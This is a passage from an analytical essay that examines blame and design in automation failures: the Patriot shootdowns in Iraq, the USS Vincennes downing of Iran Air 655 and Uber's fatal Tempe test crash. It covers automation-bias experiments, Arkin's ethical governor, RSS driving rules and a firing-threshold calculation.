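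But Vasquez had more control than Elish's argument suggests. She could brake or steer at any time, and nothing blocked her view. She had probably been watching television, and it was reasonable to hold her responsible for that. Elish's argument is more persuasive as a criticism of how little legal responsibility fell on the people who had made so much depend on her attention. The NTSB's report is also a partial counterexample to Elish's argument, because it criticised Uber's management at length.

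The argument fits *Vincennes* less well. As Elish would expect, the Pentagon defended the machine and attributed the errors to people, but it did not punish them. Rogers also had real authority, since he took his ship into the battle, decided how long to wait and turned the firing key. The tactical information coordinator is a better example of a person with limited control, because he had no say in where the ship went or how its screens displayed altitude. The inquiry attributed much of the error to his state of mind, but it removed his name from the public report and found him neither negligent nor culpable.

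Only one of the two Patriot shootdowns closely resembles what Elish describes. In that case, the tactical director faced a proposed reprimand, though he or she apparently never meant to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder and cleared the crew who had fired.

These outcomes may depend more on who investigated than on who was nearest to the controls. The US armed forces judged their own members, and punishing them could have drawn attention to the superiors who had written their rules and, in Rogers's case, approved the decision to engage. Vasquez had no such protection, because civilian authorities outside Uber decided whether to prosecute her.

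## The view that the operators had a task nobody could do reliably

Blaming an operator makes sense only if a competent person could have done the job. In the Iraq war, two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units destroyed friendly aircraft. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, had doubts about whether a competent person could do a Patriot crew's job. He asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when its work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

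Hawley, who led the laboratory's study, called the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". He thought the Army had given its crews a job that people do badly and had prepared them poorly for it.

### Hawley's chain of causes

Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. He did not want another account of what each operator had done, because the Army's boards of inquiry had already covered that. Hawley's team read the boards' documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Hawley then described a chain of causes that began years before the war.

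It starts with what he calls "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without considering what this does to the people who remain. Patriot's crews had to handle whatever the machine could not. The designers paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, or how the Army should train the crews.

The role of Patriot crews changed so gradually that the Army continued to train, test and staff them as if they were still operators. The first Patriot was only one step more advanced than the Hawk missile system it followed, and its crews largely operated it themselves. Over 25 years the Army added more automation to cope with harder threats, until the crews were mainly supervising the system.

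Hawley also criticises the Army's handling of known errors. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and training and operating procedures did not reflect the test results. Developers looked for technical solutions, such as artificial intelligence and sensors that could recognise an aircraft without a transponder reply. Meanwhile, they assumed that crews would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether crews could. This is the most damaging part of Hawley's case, because the crews could hardly watch for errors they had not been told to expect.

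Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war. Hawley describes the same culture that the RAF board criticised, in which crews trusted the system "without question". They still believed that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

Training reinforced this belief. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up their equipment, by repeating a routine until it was smooth. An Army board criticised these "rote drills". Evaluators also tested crews on drills, so crews and their commanders could mistake a good drill for readiness to fight. A 2003 Army briefing obtained by Government Executive supports Hawley on this point and predates his study. It warned that Patriot's control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and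 that some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

Finally, the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the van from which a battery fires and in the battalion's command centre. After 1991 it had used less experienced crews and given them less training. One Army board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

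According to Hawley, these conditions led to automation bias, meaning that crews relied on the system's output more than its reliability warranted. They monitored the system less closely and were too ready to follow its recommendations.

The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for a war with few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

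The chain is plausible but hard to test. Hawley describes it as a broad, conceptual explanation and does not measure how much each link contributed. The same training and culture were present in the nine successful engagements and whenever a battery tracked a friendly aircraft without firing. The chain therefore explains why a crew was likely to act on a false label once one appeared, but not why one appeared on those two nights.

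Hawley had also held this view since at least 1992, when he wrote an unpublished paper warning about the use of Patriot's automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. That is impressive, but it also means Hawley began his investigation with an explanation already in mind.

### What experiments show about monitoring

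The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person gets less practice at the task but has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the task is hardest. Bainbridge also cited evidence that even a motivated person can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour before losing attention.

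Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which Hawley uses throughout, distinguishes several ways the use of automation can go wrong. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, and "disuse" is ignoring it, often after too many false alarms. "Abuse" is what Hawley calls undisciplined automation. Under these definitions, designers bear some of the responsibility, because an operator's misuse may result from the designers' abuse.

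Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured the monitoring problem in a 1993 experiment. Volunteers used a simple flight simulator in 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. The first group caught about 33 per cent of the faults the automation missed, and the second group caught about 82 per cent. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught nearly all of these faults.

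A second experiment, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), tested what people do when a machine gives them wrong advice. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that prompted them and some without. When the computer gave no prompt for an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

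More recent experiments have used military decisions. In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, volunteers controlling a simulated drone decided whether a person was an enemy or a civilian after seeing a rapid series of images. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, volunteers reversed their decision more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 to roughly 50 per cent. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with help from a person or an algorithm. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were less inclined to.

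None of these volunteers was a trained air-defence crew member, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The experiments also fit the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. Skitka's students had a correct instrument in front of them and ignored it. In the F/A-18 case, an operator could have checked the speed of the supposed missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. The crew that shot down the Tornado did consult a second source, IFF, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the software's mistake. They may have trusted the machine too much, but they had little other information.

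Automation bias does not explain *Vincennes* at all, because the officers there believed their colleagues over a computer that was right.

The experiments do not show that monitoring is impossible either. In the 1993 study, similar volunteers caught a third of the faults under some conditions and nearly all of them under others, depending on how the automation behaved and what other tasks they had. Alpha Battery, which reportedly held its fire on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, also had more time than the battery that fired. Operators therefore could not do the task reliably under the conditions the Army had created, though they might have under others.

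Hawley has become more pessimistic about whether people can supervise such systems reliably. In 2007 he recommended more expert crews as one of two main remedies. By 2017 he was "no longer sure" what training would be adequate for supervising such a system, and he wrote that expecting people to supervise complex automation reliably was in many respects unreasonable. He also wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

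### One operator and a reliable car

The NTSB applied the same research to Uber's test car. Because of automation complacency, a better automated system can make its operator less attentive. The NTSB had already found that drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Those cars were production models that could steer and keep their distance but needed constant supervision.

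Uber's working rules took little account of this. The company required a break only after four and a half hours of sustained driving, although it recommended one after two and a half. Watching a road is more varied than watching a gauge, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit does not apply directly, but four and a half hours is far longer. An operator working alone also had to attend to the tablet. In the 1993 experiment, people missed the machine's failures because they had other tasks.

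It is less clear that this research explains what Rafaela Vasquez did. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but it also called the long glance on her first lap a clear example of deliberate distraction. Her account began streaming a television programme two minutes after she left the garage, too early for a long, boring drive to have worn down her attention. If complacency was responsible, it must have developed during the 73 earlier times she had completed the loop with the computer driving. That is plausible, but the laboratory experiments tested only whether people failed to notice a gauge, which is different from choosing to start a programme.

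A company can plan for both. The NTSB used the term "safety culture" for the values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages risk. It compared Uber's test group with the four parts of a standard safety management system.

| Part of the system | Its purpose | What the NTSB found at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods and responsibilities | No corporate safety plan; existing rules applied inconsistently |
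| Risk management | Identifies hazards and adds safeguards | Too few backups for a system that everyone expected to make mistakes |
| Safety assurance | Checks that the safeguards work | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings of operators |
| Safety promotion | Makes sure that staff know and follow the rules | Operators did not individually sign the rules on phones and discipline |

Uber's handling of drug tests is evidence that the company had rules it did not enforce. Its policy required tests before employment, at random and after a crash. Vasquez had never taken one, and her supervisor did not ask for one after the crash, despite arriving at the scene immediately. The NTSB did not think that drugs had impaired her, so the missing tests did not contribute to Herzberg's death.

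The safeguards the NTSB found missing were specific, and Uber could have noticed their absence before the crash. That makes the NTSB's argument stronger than one based only on hindsight, which makes almost any organisation look careless after a fatal accident. Uber's Tempe centre had 254 operators, 16 supervisors and a camera pointing at the driver's seat in every car. Regular checks of the recordings might have revealed whether Vasquez had watched her phone on earlier shifts. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked them, so it is impossible to know whether she had.

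### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways that nobody planned for or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that there is little chance to stop. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

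Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents in this sense, and the F/A-18 case fits well. Commanders had put the launchers on standby to make the batteries safer, and by Hawley's account the order to ready them again set off the launch. The precaution had contributed to the accident, and the automatic sequence left almost no time to discover this.

The Tornado shootdown is a weaker example of Perrow's theory, because people had good reason to expect such an accident and a fairly simple way to make it less likely. Tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and the British board thought narrower criteria would have suited the threat from Iraq better. Hawley combines the two ideas. He thinks specialists can predict quite well what kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not when or how often.

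Perrow's theory fits the Tempe crash worst. The car had more than five seconds in which to brake, which is a good deal of slack, and the main problem was that Uber had removed safeguards. One part of the case does fit the theory: Uber ruled out one of those safeguards, Volvo's automatic braking, partly because of radar interference.

Gene Rochlin, a political scientist at Berkeley, made a related argument about *Vincennes* in *Trapped in the Net* (1997). He objected to treating the shootdown as human error without asking what the ship's technology and situation required of the crew. Naval crews speak of "having the bubble", which means holding one coherent picture of what is happening around the ship. The crew of *Vincennes* had to build that picture during a gun battle, from small text displays, voice circuits and screens that did not show altitude. In Rochlin's view, they lost the picture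 and could not easily tell that they had lost it.

Dotterway reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. She thought that the inquiry had overstated the role of stress and that the main failure was a lack of negative feedback, the engineering term for signals that correct an error before it grows. This fits the last minutes on *Vincennes* well, when an officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner and the computer showed it climbing, but neither changed the decision. Her argument also depends on the crew having confused two aircraft, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

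Organisational research offers a reply to Perrow. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whom Hawley cites, study "high-reliability organisations" that do dangerous and complicated work with few serious accidents. Air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft-carrier flight decks are standard examples. Rochlin helped begin this research by studying carriers in the 1980s. People in these organisations stay wary, look for small errors and try to correct them before they spread. If they can do this, accidents in complex systems are not inevitable.

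Hawley accepts the reply but thinks that Patriot units did not meet the standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He adds that becoming such an organisation is hard, and that several which managed it had to create subcultures at odds with their parent organisations. Patriot crews also get much less practice than a carrier's deck crew, which launches and recovers aircraft constantly and learns quickly when something is wrong. A Patriot crew may wait years for a real attack, and the machine handles most of the response when one comes, so the crew may find it difficult to maintain the habits of a flight deck.

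### Would a requirement for human control have helped?

Patriot was already subject to the usual policy remedy, a requirement that a person remain in control. According to Hawley, air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a rule of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and he saw little effect on how the Army developed or used them. Officials could say they had met the requirement when it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

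Current US policy uses different words. The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper explaining that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no fixed level fits every case. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain similarly refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context, and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

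The US policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit operators' judgement. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no new version seems to have been published since. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

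International talks have produced less. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). They adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those reluctant to accept one.

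Probably neither the directive's wording on human judgment nor the Geneva mandate would have saved the Tornado. The battery's crew exercised judgment before they fired, but they had no view of the wider airspace, no Mode 1 codes and no reason to doubt the label on their screen.

The F/A-18 is a closer case, because a strict rule that a person must authorise each launch would have kept the launchers from firing when the order was only to ready them. It might also have given someone time to check the track's speed. But the directive does not set such a rule, and it exempts some operator-supervised systems from its special senior review when they defend a manned site against attacks that leave little time to respond, which is close to Patriot's job. The crew believed the missile was real and aimed at them, so they might have authorised the shot anyway. Such a rule would also have made it harder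 to stop real ballistic missiles in time.

The Department of Defense directive also requires that a weapon show adequate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", which might have mattered more. A serious test of this kind in the 1990s would have presented a Patriot crew with a friendly aircraft under a false label and measured how often the crew noticed the error. But the Army already had test results that showed misclassification, and it went to war without acting on them. A stricter testing rule would have helped only if someone had the authority to keep the automatic mode switched off until crews could pass the test.

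## The view that wrong identification was the decisive fault

On this view, the decisive fault in the three cases was a wrong description, because any response rule depends on the description it is applied to. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado used their judgment, but the aircraft was wrongly identified on their screen. Similarly, a rule such as "never fire on civilians" does not protect the people aboard an airliner if it is recorded as a fighter, because whoever applies the rule relies on that record.

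A person can sometimes doubt a description, as the officer on *Vincennes* did when he told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. A program that follows explicit rules cannot do this unless its designers gave it other evidence to check. The argument should therefore be strongest for a machine that follows its rules perfectly.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has spent years designing armed robots meant to obey the laws of war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that such robots could eventually do so better than soldiers do. He cited a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

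*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype of the main safeguard, named after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The software sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It checks any proposal to fire against encoded rules and blocks the action if it would break one.

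Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, require that someone first authorise lethal force and accept responsibility for it, and that there be a military need. The governor then checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. In the 2009 design, the robot's perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, planners set a threshold, τ, for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot may not fire.

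The governor then checks the attack against the prohibitions, which programmers derive from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks it if it would break any of them. If it would break none, the governor looks for an obligation, a rule that requires the robot to attack this kind of target, and holds fire if there isn't one. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if that harm would still be too great for the target's military importance.

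In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and proposed to attack them. The governor blocked the attack because its rules protected the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, the governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would destroy a convoy without damaging a nearby hospital or apartment block, though the bomb might have killed people in a taxi. The drone had already identified the enemy correctly in both cases, so the simulations tested only how the governor handled a correct description.

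Arkin designed the governor partly to stop soldiers from deliberately harming people they know are civilians. Nobody on *Vincennes* wanted to shoot down an airliner, and the crew already accepted the rule that a governor would have enforced.

### Running Flight 655 through the governor

The prototype controlled a simulated drone, but one can follow its steps using data from *Vincennes*. Suppose programmers had prohibited it from attacking civilian aircraft and obliged it to engage any hostile military aircraft that came within 20 miles and ignored warnings. The table compares two records of the track at 0654Z that differ only in the class field. Both include the true range of 12 miles, the true altitude of 12,370 feet and the civil transponder code. The certainty of 0.9 and the threshold of 0.8 are invented, because the crew never quantified their confidence.

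| Check | Class field says "airliner" | Class field says "F-14" |
|---|---|---|
| Has a commander authorised force? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the certainty above the threshold? | Yes, 0.9 against 0.8 | Yes, 0.9 against 0.8 |
| Would the attack break a prohibition? | Yes, the target is a civilian aircraft | No |
| Does an obligation apply? | Not reached | Yes, a hostile aircraft is within 20 miles and has ignored warnings |
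| Would the attack harm too many civilians? | Not reached | No, a fighter carries no civilians |
| Result | Hold fire and report | Fire |

The wrong record does not trigger the prohibition on attacking civilian aircraft, and later checks miss the error because they use the same class field. The estimate of civilian harm is therefore zero for an aircraft with about 290 people aboard. Adding more rules that rely on that field would not have helped the passengers.

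A programmer could have added a rule requiring a second look at any aircraft that is climbing and sending a civil code. But such a rule would be a way of identifying the aircraft, so it supports the view that identification was decisive. The 2009 design allows the governor to revise an identification using outside intelligence, but Arkin and colleagues had not yet decided how it should do so.

The result also depends on the certainty assigned to the identification. If the record had kept the ship's first label, "unknown, assumed enemy", with a realistic certainty of perhaps 0.5, the governor would have blocked the shot.

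### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's reply

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, objected in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that the governor was a "back-end system" that relied on information from other systems nobody had yet developed. He argued that a robot's sensors might establish that something was a human being but very little else about that person. Programmers also had no definition of a civilian that they could write as code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey thought that even with good sensors, a robot would lack the common sense and awareness of its surroundings needed to apply these definitions.

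He gave the example of Harpy, an Israeli weapon that loiters in the air, detects radar signals and dives on any radar that its database does not list as friendly. Harpy cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery or is on the roof of a school.

Sharkey overstated his case when he wrote that the governor had no "inference engine", since the prototype included a program that drew logical conclusions from its evidence and rules. But he was right that it had no means of its own to tell a civilian from a combatant. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article that repeats much of his argument, also warns that a name like "ethical governor" can suggest abilities the program lacks.

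The difficulty of defining a civilian hardly matters for the aircraft cases. An Airbus on a scheduled flight is civilian by any definition, and nobody disputed that a British Tornado was on the American side. The crews lacked reliable evidence of what they were facing, so Sharkey's point about sensors is the relevant one. Computers have become much better at recognising objects in images since 2012, but neither Aegis nor Patriot had an image of its target.

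Arkin conceded much of this. In the 2012 paper, he and his colleagues wrote that their research assumed accurate target identification, and that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected better sensors and shared data to make it possible eventually.

Arkin (2013), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, also argued that a robot could do less harm than a soldier even when its identification is uncertain. He reasoned that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and try to find out more, instead of firing, when its certainty is below the threshold. He added that a machine need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, and cited *Vincennes* as a case where this human failing may have cost lives.

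In the case of Iran Air 655, the main Aegis computer had recorded only a civil transponder code and a steady climb. Nothing in those data would have led a machine to change "unknown" to "F-14" or to report a descent.

But Arkin's argument requires the ship to be expendable, and the captain of a cruiser cannot treat it that way. If Rogers had waited and the aircraft had been hostile, his crew might have died. Arkin lists Patriot among the autonomous weapons that already exist, yet a Patriot battery has soldiers nearby and defends other people, and waiting for certainty about a ballistic missile could mean letting it land.

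Requiring high certainty also works only if the certainty scores are accurate. Statisticians call scores calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten objects given a certainty of 0.9 are labelled correctly. The Tornado fitted Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. If programmers had turned that fit into a score without allowing for how many friendly aircraft also fitted, the system might have labelled the Tornado a missile even with a strict threshold.

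Arkin (2015) has since suggested avoiding the hardest situations by using autonomous weapons only alongside soldiers and in narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the weapons could reduce civilian deaths. In a paper published by UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, he estimated that ethical software was "likely a decade or two away" from possible use in battle. Few civilians would be present in the missions he recommends, which would make identification much easier than it was in the Persian Gulf in 1988 or Kuwait in 2003, where many civilian or friendly aircraft were flying.

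### Driving rules that assume correct perception

Engineers of automated cars have written rules that depend on correct input in the same way. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses the legal duty to take care on the road in mathematical terms. The paper came from Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS as formal obligations and permissions, there would be no accidents if every car followed the RSS rules.

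One of the rules sets the minimum distance, d, between a car and the one ahead in the same lane:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v_f² / 2b₂

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time, ρ, if it accelerates at its maximum rate, a. The third term gives the distance it then needs to stop, braking at a rate of at least b₁. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers if it brakes as hard as possible, at b₂. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

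Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. With a response time of one second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 and 8, the rule requires a gap of 56.5 metres. If the object ahead is stationary, the last term disappears and the gap rises to 81.5 metres. A car 60 metres behind a stationary object would be more than 20 metres too close. If its software recorded the object as a car moving at 20 metres per second, the distance would count as safe under the same rule.

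The guarantee covers the car's decisions, so the remaining risk lies in perception. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) states that under the assumptions of RSS, "only sensing failures could possibly lead to a safety incident". It adds that many sensing failures are harmless. For example, a car can safely miss an object 50 metres off the side of the road because the object should not affect its driving.

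The 2017 RSS paper also separates mistakes that affect safety from those that affect only comfort. For sensing, it uses a probabilistic standard from learning theory called "probably approximately correct". This is weaker than its guarantee about driving decisions, because it allows perception to fail occasionally. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) noted that researchers had not studied the link between perception errors and collisions enough, and proposed a model for estimating how often such errors make a car fail.

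A wrong label was decisive only if a correct one would have changed what the system or its crew did. In Tempe, some of the software's mistakes about Elaine Herzberg mattered much more than others. Its last label for her, "bicycle", was wrong, but it still predicted that she would be in the car's path. When it had earlier labelled her a "vehicle", it predicted that she would travel in the next lane. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would probably not have helped while the software recorded her as a stationary object outside the car's lane.

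### What a correct label would have changed

Crowe denied that the F-14 label met this test, because without it the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In his endorsement of Fogarty's inquiry, he added that the false military code was not critical either, because an attacker could send a civil code or none. The Iranian F-4s that threatened US ships on 18 April had sent no code all day. In Crowe's view, Rogers still faced a silent aircraft flying straight at him from a military airfield, and he had less than five minutes to decide and no proof that it was unconnected with the fight.

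But Crowe considered only what would have happened without the F-14 label. If the aircraft had been correctly labelled as Iran Air 655, Rogers would almost certainly have held his fire. Crowe's argument shows that avoiding the F-14 mistake might not have been enough, because the crew also needed positive evidence that the aircraft was civilian. Its civil code and steady climb were some evidence of this, and two crew members on *Sides* had recognised it as an Iran Air flight.

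Crowe may also have underestimated the harm the label did. The officer who suggested that the track was an airliner had to contradict an identification the crew had just announced. Rogers might have taken the suggestion more seriously if the track had still been unknown. But if Crowe was right that an unknown aircraft would also have been shot down, the rule for handling unknown aircraft was also at fault.

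The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case for blaming identification. If the software had labelled the track an unknown aircraft, even without recognising it as a Tornado or establishing that it was friendly, the crew would have seen no missile to defend themselves against and would presumably have held their fire.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the hardest case for this view. In Hawley's account, the track never represented Lieutenant White's aircraft, so the aircraft had no label for anyone to correct. The fault came earlier, when the system created a track for a missile that did not exist.

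A false track requires a different remedy from a misidentified aircraft, even if "misidentification" is stretched to cover both. Better recognition of friendly aircraft would not have helped if the track did not represent an aircraft. If Postol was right that the computer had connected the false missile with a real aircraft, identification matters more, because the track's speed might have revealed the mistake. Either way, engineers would have had to stop the radars from producing false tracks.

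### Uber's software rerun

Uber tested how newer software would have handled the Tempe crash by running the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before that time.

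This would have been early enough for an ordinary stop. Four seconds before impact, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 80 metres from the point of collision. It can stop in that distance by braking at an average of 2.5 metres per second squared, little more than a third of the limit Uber had set in March. The car would not have needed emergency braking, so removing action suppression probably made no difference to the result.

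The rerun still cannot show that correct classification alone would have saved her. Uber had made other changes to the software, including one that let it keep using an object's earlier positions to predict its path after reclassifying the object. To separate the effects of classification and path prediction, Uber would have had to run the old classifier with the new path prediction, and the new classifier with the old path prediction. The NTSB report describes no such tests.

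Fixing either the classification or the path prediction might have been enough to prevent the crash. Uber's March 2018 software could sometimes predict a jaywalker's path if the label stayed "pedestrian", so a stable, correct label might have worked with the existing path prediction. Software that kept a record of Herzberg's steady movement across the road might also have predicted the collision without classifying her correctly. If so, the crash required both faults, and blaming misclassification alone would be arbitrary.

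The rerun is also limited because Uber knew what had happened in this crash when it tested the new software. Success on one known case is weak evidence of how often the new version would misclassify other pedestrians.

### Passing uncertainty to the planner

An alternative to perfect identification is to pass the perception system's uncertainty to the software that plans the car's movements. Uber's software seems to have predicted paths from the single class it had assigned at that moment. Its repeated switches between "vehicle" and "other" were good evidence that the classification was unreliable, but each new label replaced the last one.

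The alternative is to give the planner a probability for each class. If it received a 50 per cent chance of a vehicle, 30 per cent of an unknown object and 20 per cent of a pedestrian, it could prepare for a person crossing the road even though "vehicle" was the most likely label. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the RSS driving rules, mentions PURSS, a version of this idea that adapts the rules to uncertain perception.

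A rough calculation suggests that caution might have reduced the speed of the Tempe collision or prevented it. The car was about 76 metres from the point of collision 3.8 seconds before impact. If it had started braking gently then, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have reached that point at about 22 miles per hour instead of 39. It would also have arrived 1.3 seconds later, by which time Herzberg would have walked about another eight feet and might have been out of its way.

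A car that slowed like this for every small chance of a pedestrian would be tiresome to ride in, and other drivers might run into it. The planner therefore needs calibrated probabilities, just as Arkin's governor does. If the perception system wrongly gives a 99 per cent probability that a person is a vehicle, passing on that figure gives the planner little reason to slow down.

People can drop the uncertainty from an identification in the same way. On *Vincennes*, the identification supervisor announced a "possible" F-14, but the tag on the large screen showed only "F-14", although it had room for the extra word.

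## The view that the rules for acting were at fault

The missing word "possible" on the large screen could have mattered only if the rules for firing took doubt into account. Sensors, software and crews will sometimes misidentify an object, however good they are. The people who write the response rules therefore have to plan for these mistakes, and a rule is bad if it lets an ordinary one cause a death.

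The people who set the rules had good reason to expect mistakes. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF query, had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, and that many training exercises had already shown the same weakness. It was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. With 41,000 flights, the 60 Patriot batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. The NTSB similarly wanted developers of automated cars to work out in advance what each failure would do on a public road.

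However, a response rule cannot eliminate errors. A stricter rule for firing makes a commander less likely to shoot down an airliner but also less likely to stop a real attack. Judging a rule therefore requires knowing how sure a commander should be before firing.

### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Let C₁ be the cost of hitting a friend or a civilian, and C₂ the cost of sparing an attacker. Correct decisions cost nothing. Firing is a mistake only if the aircraft is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − p)C₁. Holding fire is a mistake only if the aircraft is hostile, so its average cost is pC₂. Firing is the less costly choice when

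pC₂ > (1 − p)C₁

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(C₁ + C₂) > C₁, and therefore

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If hitting a friend is as bad as failing to stop an attack, the commander should fire when an attack is more likely than not. If hitting a friend is nine times as bad, the commander should be at least 90 per cent sure of an attack before firing.

Both mistakes happened in the Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of USS *Stark* did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the crew of USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, killing about 290 people. If every life counts equally, these figures give a threshold of 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89 per cent. But an attack could kill many more than 37 people, and a captain may feel a stronger duty to the crew than to strangers. If the expected loss from an attack were also 290 lives, the threshold would fall to 50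 per cent.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting, which is worthwhile if better evidence is likely to arrive while it is still possible to fire. The Tornado is the best example, since the software would probably have reclassified it after a delay. Rogers had less time, because he had already waited while the airliner flew from 20 miles away to about 10, and at its speed another minute would have brought it within four miles of his ship.

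### "Assumed hostile"

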